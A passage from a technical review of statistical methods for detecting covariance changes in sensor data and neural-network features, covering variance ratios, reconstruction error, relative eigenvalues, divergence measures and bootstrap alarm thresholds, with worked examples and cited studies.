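Tveten and Glad compared this choice with taking the lowest-variance directions or the highest-variance ones. They note that Qahtan, Harbi and colleagues (2015) chose the highest-variance directions in *A PCA-Based Change Detection Framework for Multidimensional Data Streams*. Tveten and Glad ran simulations with 100 features and 200 reference samples, and set each threshold for a 1% chance of a false alarm over 100 samples. The table gives the average number of samples between a change and the alarm,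 with each method at its best setting.

| Change | Correlations in the data | Highest-variance directions | Lowest-variance directions | Tailored choice | Each feature separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variances | Strong | 199 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Variances | Weak | 184 | 159 | 155 | 8 |
| Correlations | Strong | 50 | 11 | 22 | Cannot detect |
| Correlations | Weak | 30 | 29 | 52 | Cannot detect |

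When the features were strongly correlated, two low-variance directions were enough to detect most changes in variance almost at once. When they were weakly correlated, checking each feature's own variance detected changes far faster, probably because each principal direction then mixes many features, which dilutes a change in only one of them. The per-feature checks cannot detect a change that affects only correlations, so running them alongside the projected ratios is sensible.

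In these simulations, the tailored choice detected changes no faster than the lowest-variance directions. It did much better on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with 52 variables and 20 possible faults. To capture changes over time, Tveten and Glad joined each sample to the five before it. For one fault, the tailored versions raised an alarm after 10 to 20 samples on average, while the 20 lowest-variance directions took 758. For two other faults, every method that kept false alarms within the limit took more than 660 samples.

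### Several normal states

All these methods assume that normal data have one stable covariance. In *Sensitivity of principal components to system changes in the presence of non-stationarity*, Bette, Schreckenberg and Guhr (2022) simulated systems that switch between several normal states, as road traffic does between quiet and busy hours. Every direction was more sensitive to changes when they compared the data with the state the system should have been in than when they compared them with an average of the states. The directions that were already the most sensitive gained the most.

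For example, suppose two features have variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9 by day and 0.5 at night. Along the low-variance direction, the variance is 0.1 by day, 0.5 at night, and 0.3 in a reference that combines equal amounts of day and night data. If a fault triples the daytime variance to 0.3, the ratio is 3 against a daytime reference but 1 against the combined reference, which hides the fault. Separate references avoid this problem but require a way to identify which state should apply. A clock is enough for day and night, but other states may be harder to recognize.

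### Evidence from neural network features

Kuncheva and Faithfull worked with small tabular datasets, and Tveten and Glad with simulated sensor data. More recent studies cover the internal features of neural networks, but they score single inputs, so they provide only indirect evidence about a batch's variance ratios.

*Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) suggests why unfamiliar images might affect low-variance directions more. Familiar images deviate from their class mean mostly along the few high-variance directions that the network gives the class. A very unfamiliar image's deviation aligns with no particular direction, so it spreads over the many directions where familiar images hardly vary. By the paper's measure, very unfamiliar images deviate along nearly ten times as many directions as familiar ones.

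Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, measured the effect in medical images. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, on the features of familiar images. They then computed the principal directions of the residuals, the parts it failed to rebuild. Fewer than a third of these directions held over 90% of the residual variance. For images of breast cells from another collection, they divided the mean squared residual along each direction by its value for familiar images. On average, this ratio was 1.64 times larger in the low-variance directions than in the high-variance ones.

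The difference is moderate and comes from a single pair of image collections. It also concerns residuals, and the raw features might behave differently. A mean squared residual includes any shift in the mean, so part of the 1.64 may not reflect greater variance.

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) may be a counterexample. In its experiments, an artifact's color strongly affected how well feature-based detectors recognized images containing it. The paper's hypothesis is that differences in color lie along high-variance directions, which many of these detectors give little weight.

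The useful directions also differ from model to model. Janiak and colleagues repeated their detection tests with only the first or only the last principal directions of the within-class covariance. For some models a few leading directions were enough, while a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, got its best results mainly from the low-variance directions.

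They also measured how much further unfamiliar images deviated along each direction than familiar ones, relative to the normal variance. A larger average difference did not always mean better detection. One version of BEiT v2 had larger differences than another along many directions, yet detected unfamiliar images no better. A direction with a large average difference helps little if familiar images also vary widely along it.

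A direction with low variance can still matter to the classifier. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that variance and importance have no theoretical connection. In the model it examined, the direction that has no effect on the predicted probabilities was particularly well aligned with the direction of highest variance. A large change along the highest-variance direction may therefore barely affect the predictions, while a small change along another direction may alter them.

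Given this evidence, a monitor for network features should cover every direction unless tests on the model justify a narrower choice. If the batches are too small to judge hundreds of ratios separately, the operator can average the log ratios within a few groups of directions. The low-variance group can be the directions that together hold less than a set percentage of the variance, as in *Modality-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Multi-Modal Action Recognition* (2026).

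### Reconstruction error and what it misses

Reconstruction error summarizes all the low-variance directions in one number. The monitor keeps the top K reference directions as the columns of a matrix $U_K$, projects each input onto the subspace they span, and measures the squared distance between the input and its projection:

$$e(x) = \lVert (x-\mu) - U_K U_K^\top (x-\mu) \rVert^2 ,$$

where μ is the reference mean. If the monitor centers a batch on its own mean instead, the average error is essentially the batch's variance outside the retained subspace:

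$$\sum_{i>K} v_i^\top S_1 v_i = \sum_{i>K} \lambda_i r_i .$$

With K = 1, the average error is 1 for the example reference, 1.5 for batch A, 4 for B and 1.75 for C. *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) also reports that unfamiliar images spread more outside the top subspace, though the evidence is mainly plots from small experiments.

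The formula weights each ratio by its reference variance, so discarded directions with high variance can mask changes in those with low variance. Suppose the discarded directions have variances of 2, 1 and 0.01. If the smallest variance grows tenfold, the total rises by only 3%, from 3.01 to 3.10.

Di Salvo and colleagues found the same problem with their autoencoder. When they added up the squared residuals, the average AUROC over five tests was 0.816. Dividing by the normal variance in each direction raised it to 0.860. Ordinary PCA reconstruction error, a simpler method, did almost as well on the same tests, at 0.850.

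Reconstruction error misses any change confined to the retained subspace. If the variance along the first reference direction rises from 4 to 40 while the other stays at 1, the average error with K = 1 is still 1. Hotelling's T-squared covers this case. It is the Mahalanobis distance, squared and restricted to the retained directions:

$$T^2(x) = \sum_{i\le K} \frac{(v_i^\top (x-\mu))^2}{\lambda_i} .$$

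For a batch centered on its own mean, the average T-squared is essentially the sum of the first K ratios, so it is about K when nothing has changed. In the example, it rises from 1 to 10. Factories have long monitored the two measures together, usually with an alarm when either is too high. A batch monitor should also raise an alarm when either is too low. In batch B, T-squared falls to 0.25, and a frozen camera would reduce both measures to zero.

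Opposite changes can still cancel in the sum of the ratios. If K = 2 and the variances change from 8 and 4 to 4 and 6, the ratios are 0.5 and 1.5, which add up to the normal value of 2. The change is still visible in the individual ratios, which the monitor has already computed.

The average T-squared also depends on which mean is subtracted. With the reference mean, shifting a batch's mean by 2 along a direction of variance 4 adds 1 to the average, the same as doubling the variance along that direction. Subtracting the batch's own mean removes the effect of the shift, so only the change in variance is measured.

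The textbook thresholds for these measures can produce far more false alarms than intended. Tveten and Glad set them for a false-alarm probability of 1% on the Tennessee Eastman data but got 18%. The formula for T-squared assumes Gaussian data that are independent over time, but the plant's measurements were strongly dependent.

### A check on skin images

Attia and Mukherjee (2026), in *CAMEO*, used reconstruction error to check whether a skin-cancer classifier had received unfamiliar images. The training collection, HAM10000, contains mostly light skin. They took internal features of 1,500 training images and kept the top 64 principal directions. For each new image, they computed the share of its squared deviation from the training mean that lies inside this subspace:

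$$R^2(x) = 1 - \frac{e(x)}{\lVert x-\mu \rVert^2} .$$

They set the threshold at the 5th percentile of the scores on validation images, which was 0.9426, so 95% of those images passed by construction. The check then gave the following results:

| Images | Number | Average R² | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation images from HAM10000 | 1,498 | 0.966 | 95.0% |
| Test images from HAM10000 | 342 | 0.965 | 93.3% |
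| Images of dark skin from another archive | 100 | 0.929 | 63.0% |

The test images are a useful control because neither the directions nor the threshold came from them. About 17 of the 342 test images were expected to fail and 23 did, a difference that chance could explain. Of the 100 external images, 37 failed, compared with an expected 5 or so.

The classifier that supplied the features was much less accurate on the images that failed the check. It was right on 84.8% of the test images but only 64% of the external ones. Its accuracy was 81% on the 63 external images that passed, which implies about 35% on the 37 that failed. Another classifier, trained on a larger and less balanced set of the same images, was right on about 76% of those 37. The check therefore identified images that were difficult for one model, and the result may not hold for others.

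The experiment cannot show that skin tone caused the shift. The external images came from an archive that collects photographs from many clinics, so cameras, lighting and the types of lesion may also have differed. A sample of light-skinned patients from the same archive would have helped separate these causes.

Because R² is a share, it can also miss an increase in the size of an image's deviation. R² stays the same if the deviation doubles in every direction, and it rises if the deviation grows only inside the subspace. For example, an image with a squared deviation of 95 inside the subspace and 5 outside has an R² of 0.95. If the part inside grows tenfold, R² becomes 950/955 ≈ 0.995, and a highly unusual image passes more easily than before. Recording the reconstruction error and T-squared separately would reveal both changes.

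## One measure for size and direction: eigenvalues of the relative covariance

In an earlier example, the coordinates along the two reference directions gained a covariance of 1, but both projected variance ratios stayed at 1. A monitor can detect such a change by rescaling the data so that the reference has the same variance in every direction, then measuring how the batch varies on the new scale.

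### Whitening by the reference

This rescaling is called whitening. For each batch input, centered on the batch's mean, the monitor does the following:

1. Compute the input's coordinates along the reference principal directions $v_i$.
2. Divide each coordinate by the reference standard deviation along that direction, $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$.
3. Convert the result back to the original axes.

Together, these steps multiply the input by the matrix

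$$S_0^{-1/2} = \sum_i \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda_i}}\, v_i v_i^\top .$$

Whitening turns the reference covariance into the identity matrix, so one unit in any direction is one reference standard deviation. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* applies the same transformation to changes in the mean, to stop features with large variances from dominating the result. Whitening the batch gives the relative covariance:

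$$R = S_0^{-1/2}\, S_1\, S_0^{-1/2} .$$

Because $S_0^{-1/2} v_i = v_i / \sqrt{\lambda_i}$, the entry of R for two reference directions i and j is

$$v_i^\top R\, v_j = \frac{v_i^\top S_1 v_j}{\sqrt{\lambda_i \lambda_j}} .$$

When i = j, this is the projected variance ratio $r_i$. In the coordinates of the reference directions, R therefore has the ratios on its diagonal and the scaled covariances between different directions, which the ratios omit, in its other entries. In the example above, the diagonal entries are 1 and 1, and the off-diagonal entry is 1/√(4 × 1) = 0.5. The eigenvalues of R, called relative eigenvalues, are 1.5 and 0.5. Both would be 1 if the covariance had not changed, so they reveal the change.

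If all the relative eigenvalues equal 1, the covariances are identical. The identity is the only symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues are all 1, so R is the identity and $S_1 = S_0^{1/2} R\, S_0^{1/2} = S_0$.

For batch C, the reference rotated by 30 degrees, whitening halves the first feature and leaves the second as it is:

$$S_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3.25 & 1.30 \\ 1.30 & 1.75 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.81 & 0.65 \\ 0.65 & 1.75 \end{pmatrix} .$$

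The diagonal entries of R sum to 2.5625 before rounding, and its determinant is 1, so the relative eigenvalues solve $\rho^2 - 2.5625\rho + 1 = 0$. They are 2.08 and 0.48, whereas Janiak and colleagues' relative eigenvalue shifts were both zero.

The relative eigenvalues respond to changes in both size and direction but don't show which has changed. A batch that kept the reference directions but had variances of 8.33 and 0.48 along them would also have relative eigenvalues of 2.08 and 0.48. This is because whitening turns the reference ellipse into a circle, which has no long axis to measure a rotation against. The operator still needs the ordinary eigenvalues and principal directions to tell whether the data have rotated or stretched.

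### Finding where the change lies

For any direction u, the ratio of batch variance to reference variance is $u^\top S_1 u / u^\top S_0 u$. Substituting $w = S_0^{1/2} u$ turns this into $w^\top R w / w^\top w$, which is largest when w is the first eigenvector of R. The largest relative eigenvalue is therefore the greatest variance ratio over all directions, and the smallest is the lowest. Software can find both without computing a square root of $S_0$, by solving the generalized eigenvalue problem

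$$S_1 u = \rho\, S_0 u .$$

In batch C, variance increases most along the direction 76 degrees from the first feature, rising from 1.18 to 2.47. It decreases most at −46 degrees, falling from 2.47 to 1.18. Neither is a principal direction of the reference or the batch, and the two are not perpendicular. De Oliveira, Garg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA* that such directions are perpendicular only in the whitened space.

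*The Inappropriate Symmetries of Multivariate Statistical Analysis in Geometric Morphometrics* (Bookstein, 2016) uses the method to find which aspects of biological shape vary relatively more in one sample than in another. Neuroscientists use a similar comparison to find what a neuron responds to. *Spike-triggered covariance* (Samengo and Gollisch, 2012) compares the stimuli that came just before the neuron fired with all the stimuli shown, to find directions in which the variance differs.

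The vector u is easy to misread. It gives the weights for combining the features into the score whose variance changed most, and these weights may not match how the change affected each feature. Suppose electrical interference adds the same random value, with variance 1, to both features of the example reference. The relative eigenvalues are 2.25 and 1, and the weights for the larger one are in the ratio 1 to 4. The second feature gets more weight because its normal variance is smaller, which makes the interference easier to detect there. Someone who looked only at the weights might mainly blame the second sensor, even though the interference affected both features equally.

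Multiplying the weights by the reference covariance recovers the pattern. Here $S_0 u$ is proportional to (4 × 1, 1 × 4) = (4, 4), which correctly shows that the interference affects both features equally. In general, if each $u_k$ is scaled so that $u_k^\top S_0 u_k = 1$ and $p_k = S_0 u_k$, the whole change is a sum of such patterns:

$$S_1 - S_0 = \sum_k (\rho_k - 1)\, p_k p_k^\top .$$

The investigator can still use the weights to find examples by computing the score $u^\top x$ for every centered input in the batch and inspecting the inputs with the most extreme scores.

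de Oliveira and colleagues tested this kind of analysis on photographs of faces. One set showed happy and angry expressions, and the other showed the same people with neutral expressions. The directions with the greatest relative increase in variance reflected facial expression, and the first one separated happy from angry faces, although the method had no expression labels. An older method subtracts a multiple of one covariance from the other. With one of the two multiples that its automatic procedure suggested, it grouped the faces by skin color instead, which varied equally in both sets.

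Versions of their method report ρ, ρ − 1 or (ρ − 1)/(ρ + 1). All three give the same directions because each quantity increases with ρ. The last is convenient for a dashboard because it always lies between −1 and 1. For batch C, its values are 0.35 and −0.35.

A relative eigenvalue can differ from 1 simply because the variance in another direction changed. Samengo and Gollisch show this with stimuli arranged in a ring, where selecting stimuli by one coordinate also changes the variance of the other. Internal features scaled to length 1 have a similar constraint, because their total variance stays close to 1 if their mean stays near zero. With 100 directions of variance 0.01 each, raising one to 0.04 leaves 0.96 for the other 99, so their ratios fall to about 0.97 on average. An investigator should therefore look for eigenvalues that stand apart from the rest, rather than any that differ from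 1.

### Four divergences from one set of eigenvalues

For an alarm, it is convenient to combine the relative eigenvalues into one number. *Bootstrap-Calibrated Spectral Divergence Tests for Online Detection of Covariance Matrix Changes* gives four ways of doing so. Let P₀ and P₁ be Gaussian distributions with mean zero and the covariances of the reference and the batch. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
D_{KL}(P_1 \Vert P_0) &= \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j (\rho_j - \ln \rho_j - 1), \\
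D_{KL}(P_0 \Vert P_1) &= \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j (1/\rho_j + \ln \rho_j - 1), \\
D_J &= \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j (\rho_j + 1/\rho_j - 2), \\
D_B &= \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \ln \frac{1+\rho_j}{2\sqrt{\rho_j}} .
\end{aligned}
$$

The first two are Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences. $D_{KL}(P_1 \Vert P_0)$ is the average, over inputs from the batch distribution $P_1$, of the logarithm of how much more probable they are under $P_1$ than under the reference distribution $P_0$. The other KL divergence swaps the two distributions. The Jeffreys divergence $D_J$ is the sum of the two. The Bhattacharyya distance $D_B$ applies the formula that Kuncheva and Faithfull used for single directions to each direction and sums the results.

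All four are zero if the covariances agree and positive otherwise. If the data are not Gaussian, the formulas still measure a difference between covariances, but they no longer give the divergence between the actual distributions.

For batch C, the relative eigenvalues add up to 2.5625 and their logarithms sum to zero, so $D_{KL}(P_1 \Vert P_0)$ is (2.5625 − 2)/2 = 0.281. $D_{KL}(P_0 \Vert P_1)$ has the same value because the eigenvalues are reciprocals of each other. The Jeffreys divergence is 0.5625 and the Bhattacharyya distance is 0.066.

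For batch A, whose variances both grew by half, the KL divergence $D_{KL}(P_1 \Vert P_0)$ is 0.095 and $D_{KL}(P_0 \Vert P_1)$ is 0.072. The gap widens for large changes. If one variance grows a hundredfold, the values are 47.2 and 1.8, and if it falls to a hundredth, the two values swap. A monitor that uses only $D_{KL}(P_1 \Vert P_0)$ therefore gives a much higher score to a sensor that becomes noisy than to one that loses its variation. The Jeffreys and Bhattacharyya measures give the same value whether a variance grows or shrinks by a given factor.

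When every relative eigenvalue is close to 1, the four measures become multiples of the same quantity. Writing $\rho_j = 1 + h_j$ with small $h_j$ gives

$$D_{KL} \approx \frac{1}{4}\sum_j h_j^2, \qquad D_J \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_j h_j^2, \qquad D_B \approx \frac{1}{16}\sum_j h_j^2 ,$$

where the first formula holds for both KL divergences. Near no change, Jeffreys is therefore twice either KL divergence and eight times Bhattacharyya. The text of *Bootstrap-Calibrated Spectral Divergence Tests* gives both multiples as four, but its own formulas imply two and eight. Each measure needs its own alarm threshold.

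Each relative eigenvalue contributes a separate term to the sum, so the monitor can list the directions that account for most of a divergence. In batch C, the direction that gained variance contributes 0.174 of the 0.281 in $D_{KL}(P_1 \Vert P_0)$, and the one that lost variance contributes 0.107. Ranking directions by ρ alone would put those that lost variance last. *Divergence Maximizing Linear Projection for Supervised Dimension Reduction* (2024) shows that when all relative eigenvalues are above 1, the largest mark the most informative directions, and when all are below 1, the smallest do. When some are above 1 and others below, the operator should rank directions by their terms in the sum.

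Bookstein gives another summary of the same eigenvalues, the distance $\sqrt{\sum_j (\ln \rho_j)^2}$, which is 1.04 for batch C. If the variance along one direction doubles, the distance from the reference is 0.69 and $D_{KL}(P_1 \Vert P_0)$ is 0.15. If the variance doubles again, the distance doubles to 1.39, while $D_{KL}(P_1 \Vert P_0)$ rises more than fivefold, to 0.81.

### Distances that depend on units and large variances

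Two other measures compare whole covariance matrices without whitening. The normalized Frobenius distance is the entry-by-entry comparison from the first section. The Fréchet distance between two Gaussian distributions has a part for the mean and a part for the covariance. The covariance part is

$$F = \operatorname{tr}\!\left(S_0 + S_1 - 2\,(S_0^{1/2} S_1 S_0^{1/2})^{1/2}\right).$$

If both covariances have the same principal directions, F is the sum of the squared differences between their standard deviations along each direction. For batch A, F is (√6 − 2)² + (√1.5 − 1)² ≈ 0.25. For batch C, whose principal directions differ from the reference's, the full formula gives 0.46.

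*Geometry-Aware Discretization Error of Diffusion Models* (Hurault, Moreau and Peyré, 2026) describes the Fréchet Inception Distance, the version computed on image features, as the most common measure of generated image quality. *Performance Drift Detection in Machine Learning as a Service* (Kanneganti, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) uses a Fréchet score to monitor the sensor data that customers send to a black-box cloud model. It adds a second score for how changes in the data affect the model's behavior, since inputs can shift without harming accuracy.

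Neither distance survives a change of units in a single feature. Suppose we record the second feature in a unit ten times smaller, for both the reference and batch C, so that all its values are ten times larger:

| Measure for batch C | Original units | Second feature × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative eigenvalue shifts | 0% and 0% | +76% and −43% |
| Angle between first principal directions | 30° | 4° |
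| Normalized Frobenius distance | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Fréchet distance, covariance part | 0.46 | 11.6 |
| Relative eigenvalues | 2.08 and 0.48 | 2.08 and 0.48 |

Changing a feature's unit doesn't change the relative eigenvalues, because whitening divides out the unit. Any invertible linear mixing of the features also leaves them the same, as long as the monitor applies it to both the reference and the batch. The same is true of the four divergences and Bookstein's distance, because they depend only on the relative eigenvalues. Dividing each feature by its reference standard deviation keeps the other measures from changing with the unit, but general mixing can still change them.

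The measures also give different weights to large and small variances. Hurault and colleagues show that if a small change does not alter the principal directions, the Fréchet covariance part is about a quarter of the sum of $\Delta_i^2/\lambda_i$, where $\lambda_i$ is the reference variance along direction i and $\Delta_i$ is its change. A relative change of h therefore contributes $\lambda_i h^2/4$, which is proportional to the reference variance. The same change contributes $h^2/4$ to a KL divergence, whatever the variance, and $\lambda_i^2 h^2$ to the squared Frobenius distance.

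Take a reference with variances of 10 and 0.1:

| Measure | Small variance doubles, 0.1 to 0.2 | Large variance rises 20%, 10 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized Frobenius distance | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Fréchet distance, covariance part | 0.017 | 0.091 |
| $D_{KL}(P_1 \Vert P_0)$ | 0.153 | 0.009 |

The Frobenius and Fréchet distances react more to the 20% rise, while the KL divergence reacts 17 times more strongly to the doubling.

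Sampling noise is a good reason to prefer relative changes. The error in an estimated variance is roughly proportional to the variance, so high-variance directions contribute the most noise to an unwhitened difference. De Oliveira and colleagues demonstrated this with two simulated 100-dimensional datasets, each with extra variance in a different pair of low-variance dimensions. With 1,000 samples, the eigenvectors of the raw difference between the covariances mostly reflected noise in the high-variance dimensions. Normalizing by the variance recovered the correct dimensions.

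### Dividing by a poorly estimated reference

Whitening only reduces noise if the reference is good, because it divides by the reference eigenvalues, including the smallest and least reliable ones.

Bao, Cheong and colleagues (2026), in *A spectral approach for online covariance change point detection*, use a formula for the size of this effect. They work with the matrix $S_0^{-1} S_1$, which has the same eigenvalues as R. Let $c_0$ be the number of features per reference sample and $c_1$ the number per batch sample, with $c_0$ below 1. If nothing has changed, then for large matrices the relative eigenvalues spread between

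$$\left(\frac{1-h}{1-c_0}\right)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \left(\frac{1+h}{1-c_0}\right)^2, \qquad h = \sqrt{c_0 + c_1 - c_0 c_1} .$$

If $c_1$ is above 1, there are also eigenvalues of zero. For 100 features and a batch of 400, the formula gives:

| Reference samples | Relative eigenvalues if nothing has changed | Their average |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.25 to 2.25 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 to 2.32 | 1.01 |
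| 1,000 | 0.23 to 3.04 | 1.11 |
| 200 | 0.18 to 12.8 | 2.00 |
| 125 | 0.15 to 92 | 5.00 |

With 125 reference samples, an ordinary batch could seem to have 92 times the normal variance along one direction. Even with a perfect reference, batch C's larger relative eigenvalue, 2.08, would be within the normal range for a batch of this size. The largest relative eigenvalue is less precise than a variance ratio along a direction fixed in advance, so it is worth tracking both.

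Unlike the earlier formula for ordinary eigenvalues, this one does not require the features to have equal variances, because a linear transformation can turn any true covariance into the identity without changing the relative eigenvalues. The formula still assumes independent samples without very heavy tails.

Shrinking the reference covariance keeps the divisors away from zero, but the result then depends on the units again, because shrinkage pulls the covariance towards equal variances in whatever units the features have. Another option is to drop directions in which the reference has almost no variance, as the software by de Oliveira and colleagues does. A monitor that does this should track the batch's variance in those directions separately, or it would miss a fault that makes a previously constant feature start to vary.

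If a batch has no more samples than features, at least one relative eigenvalue is zero, which makes all four divergences and Bookstein's distance infinite. The Frobenius and Fréchet distances remain finite, even if the reference is singular too. The monitor can use these distances instead or, if the reference is reliable, the projected variance ratios.

### The measures side by side

The next table gives exact values for the three example batches, without sampling noise. The last column shows whether a measure always stays the same when one feature's units change in both the reference and the batch. The projected ratios stay the same in this example because the features lie along the reference directions, but in general these ratios can change.

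| Measure | No change | Batch A: variances × 1.5 | Batch B: turned 90° | Batch C: turned 30° | Survives a change of units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 5 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 | No |
| Relative eigenvalue shifts | 0%, 0% | +50%, +50% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | No |
| Participation ratio | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.47 | No |
| Angle between first principal directions | 0° | 0° | 90° | 30° | No |
| Projector distance, K = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.71 | No |
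| Projected variance ratios | 1, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.25, 4 | 0.81, 1.75 | No |
| Average reconstruction error, K = 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 1.75 | No |
| Average T-squared, K = 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.81 | No |
| Normalized Frobenius distance | 0 | 0.50 | 1.03 | 0.51 | No |
| Fréchet distance, covariance part | 0 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.46 | No |
| Relative eigenvalues | 1, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 | 4, 0.25 | 2.08, 0.48 | Yes |
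| $D_{KL}(P_1 \Vert P_0)$ | 0 | 0.095 | 1.125 | 0.281 | Yes |
| $D_{KL}(P_0 \Vert P_1)$ | 0 | 0.072 | 1.125 | 0.281 | Yes |
| Jeffreys divergence | 0 | 0.167 | 2.25 | 0.5625 | Yes |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 0 | 0.020 | 0.223 | 0.066 | Yes |
| Bookstein's log distance | 0 | 0.57 | 1.96 | 1.04 | Yes |

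## Setting the alarm threshold and monitoring over time

The last table gives exact values, but a real monitor works with estimates, which differ somewhat between reference and batch even if the distribution has not changed. The alarm threshold must be above most of this noise.

### Why a fixed limit fails

Suppose an operator decides to raise an alarm whenever a relative eigenvalue exceeds 2, meaning that the variance along some direction seems to have doubled. With 100 features, 1,000 reference samples and batches of 400, the relative eigenvalues run from about 0.23 to 3.04 with no shift at all, by the formula from Bao and colleagues in the previous section. Between these limits, a and b, the eigenvalues have the density

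$$f(x) = \frac{(1-c_0)\sqrt{(b-x)(x-a)}}{2\pi x\,(c_0 x + c_1)},$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are again the numbers of features per reference sample and per batch sample. The area under this curve above 2 is 0.13, so about 13 of the 100 relative eigenvalues exceed 2 in an ordinary batch. The rule would raise an alarm every time.

With 100,000 reference samples and batches of 10,000, the relative eigenvalues range only from 0.80 to 1.22. The same rule would almost never raise a false alarm, but it would miss an 80% increase in variance along one direction.

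Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, found the same problem with the population stability index, which compares histograms of one feature and has a usual alarm threshold of 0.2. Singh drew 30 daily batches from the reference data, a table with 14 features, so every alarm was false. The index raised alarms on all 30 days with batches of 50, on 29 days with batches of 100, on an average of 1.6 days with batches of 200, and on no days with batches of 300.

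### Thresholds from simulated batches

The alternative is to simulate batches without a shift and see how large the measure gets. Çadırcı and Singull, in *Bootstrap-Calibrated Spectral Divergence Tests*, do this for the four divergences with a parametric bootstrap:

1. Estimate the reference covariance from the $n_0$ real reference samples.
2. Draw $n_0$ artificial inputs from a Gaussian distribution with that covariance, and k more to serve as an artificial batch.
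3. Estimate a covariance from each artificial set, with the same shrinkage as in the real monitor, and compute the divergence between the two.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. For a false-alarm rate α, choose the threshold that a share α of the simulated divergences exceeds.

Step 2 redraws both the reference and the batch, although the paper's introduction describes keeping one side fixed. Redrawing the reference matters because the real one also contains sampling error. In the example with 1,000 reference samples, a simulation that treated the reference as exact would produce relative eigenvalues between 0.25 and 2.25. Real ones reach 3.04, so the threshold would be far too low.

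The resulting false-alarm rate is an average over all the references the operator might have collected, so a monitor with an unusually inaccurate reference will raise more false alarms than planned.

### Dividing the false-alarm budget

A monitor tests every window, so at a false-alarm rate of 5% per window, 200 windows produce ten false alarms on average and almost certainly at least one. Çadırcı and Singull instead limit the chance of any false alarm over a planned period and divide that limit equally among the windows. A 5% limit over 200 windows gives each window a false-alarm rate of 0.025%. The overall limit holds even if the results of different windows depend on one another, because the chance of at least one false alarm is never more than the sum of the separate chances.

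An operator who runs two window lengths in parallel must also divide the false-alarm budget between them. If windows of 50 inputs and windows of 100 each get half of the 5% budget over 10,000 inputs, the allowed false-alarm rate is 0.0125% for each of the 200 short windows and 0.025% for each of the 100 long ones.

Such low rates require many resamples. With only 1,000 simulated divergences, the best available threshold for a rate of 0.025% is the largest one. If nothing changes and the 200 real windows behave like the simulated ones, each of the 1,200 values is equally likely to be the largest. The chance that at least one real window exceeds the threshold is then 200/1,200, or 17%, more than three times the intended 5%. The operator needs 40,000 resamples to set a threshold with ten simulated values above it.

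### How well the bootstrap test works

Çadırcı and Singull tested their procedure on Gaussian data with 10 features, using 500 reference samples, windows of 50 samples and 1,000 resamples. Without a shift, $D_{KL}(P_0 \Vert P_1)$ raised an alarm in 0.2% of the 500 simulated windows, the Jeffreys divergence in 0.4% and the Bhattacharyya distance in 0.8%. These rates correspond to one, two and four alarms, which is too few to check a target false-alarm rate as low as 0.025%.

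The next table gives the results after a shift. Each cell lists the share of runs with an alarm in the first window, the share with an alarm by the end of the run, and the average delay, measured in inputs.

| Change | $D_{KL}(P_0 \Vert P_1)$ | Jeffreys | Bhattacharyya |
|---|---|---|---|
| All variances × 1.5 | 0% / 1% / 400 | 10% / 83% / 361 | 14% / 92% / 319 |
| One variance rises | 2% / 19% / 477 | 4% / 51% / 458 | 4% / 56% / 440 |
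| One variance rises, another falls | 12% / 85% / 342 | 20% / 98% / 234 | 21% / 99% / 214 |
| Variance moves among all directions | 4% / 67% / 445 | 18% / 97% / 266 | 24% / 98% / 211 |

None of the three measures in the table detected a change in the first window more than a quarter of the time. The monitor detected most changes only because it kept testing later windows, and detection typically took four to nine windows.

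$D_{KL}(P_0 \Vert P_1)$ almost completely missed the growth in all variances because of sampling noise. With these sample sizes, the relative eigenvalues of an ordinary batch range from about 0.30 to 2.23, and this divergence gives the most weight to the smallest. Growth of 50% moves the lowest eigenvalue from 0.30 to 0.45, closer to the normal value of 1, which reduces its term in the sum from 0.57 to 0.22. The term for the highest eigenvalue rises only from 0.13 to 0.25, so the shift can make the divergence smaller. The other KL divergence, $D_{KL}(P_1 \Vert P_0)$, which the table omits, detected this growth best of all four measures. Its detection rate in the first window was above 80% even for the smallest growth tested, 25%.

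All the simulations start from the identity covariance, which no rotation changes, so they do not directly test a pure rotation. The fourth scenario must also change the eigenvalues, although the paper describes it as a change of orientation. The results still give some indication for rotations, because without shrinkage the divergences depend only on the relative eigenvalues. For batch C, the 30-degree rotation, these are 2.08 and 0.48, so one variance rises and another falls.

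### Adding up small deviations

A window test starts afresh each time, so several windows that each come close to the threshold count for nothing. A cumulative-sum monitor adds up the evidence. The version by Bao and colleagues begins with two sets of normal data, a reference that stays fixed and an initial batch that grows with every new input. After each input, the monitor does the following:

1. Update the covariance of the growing batch, and compute its relative eigenvalues $\rho_j$.
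2. Add up $f(\rho_j)$ over all the eigenvalues, where f is a chosen function such as $\log(1+\rho)$, and subtract the previous total.
3. Subtract the change expected without a shift, and divide by its standard deviation. This gives a standardized change $z_i$ for the i-th new input.
4. Add $z_i$ to a running sum, and raise an alarm if the sum has moved too far from zero.

With $f(\rho) = \rho$, the change in step 2 is the new input's squared Mahalanobis distance minus the average squared distance of the earlier inputs in the growing batch, all divided by the number of inputs in the batch. An input whose squared distance is above that average increases the sum.

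If the reference and the initial batch together contain n samples, the simplest version raises an alarm when

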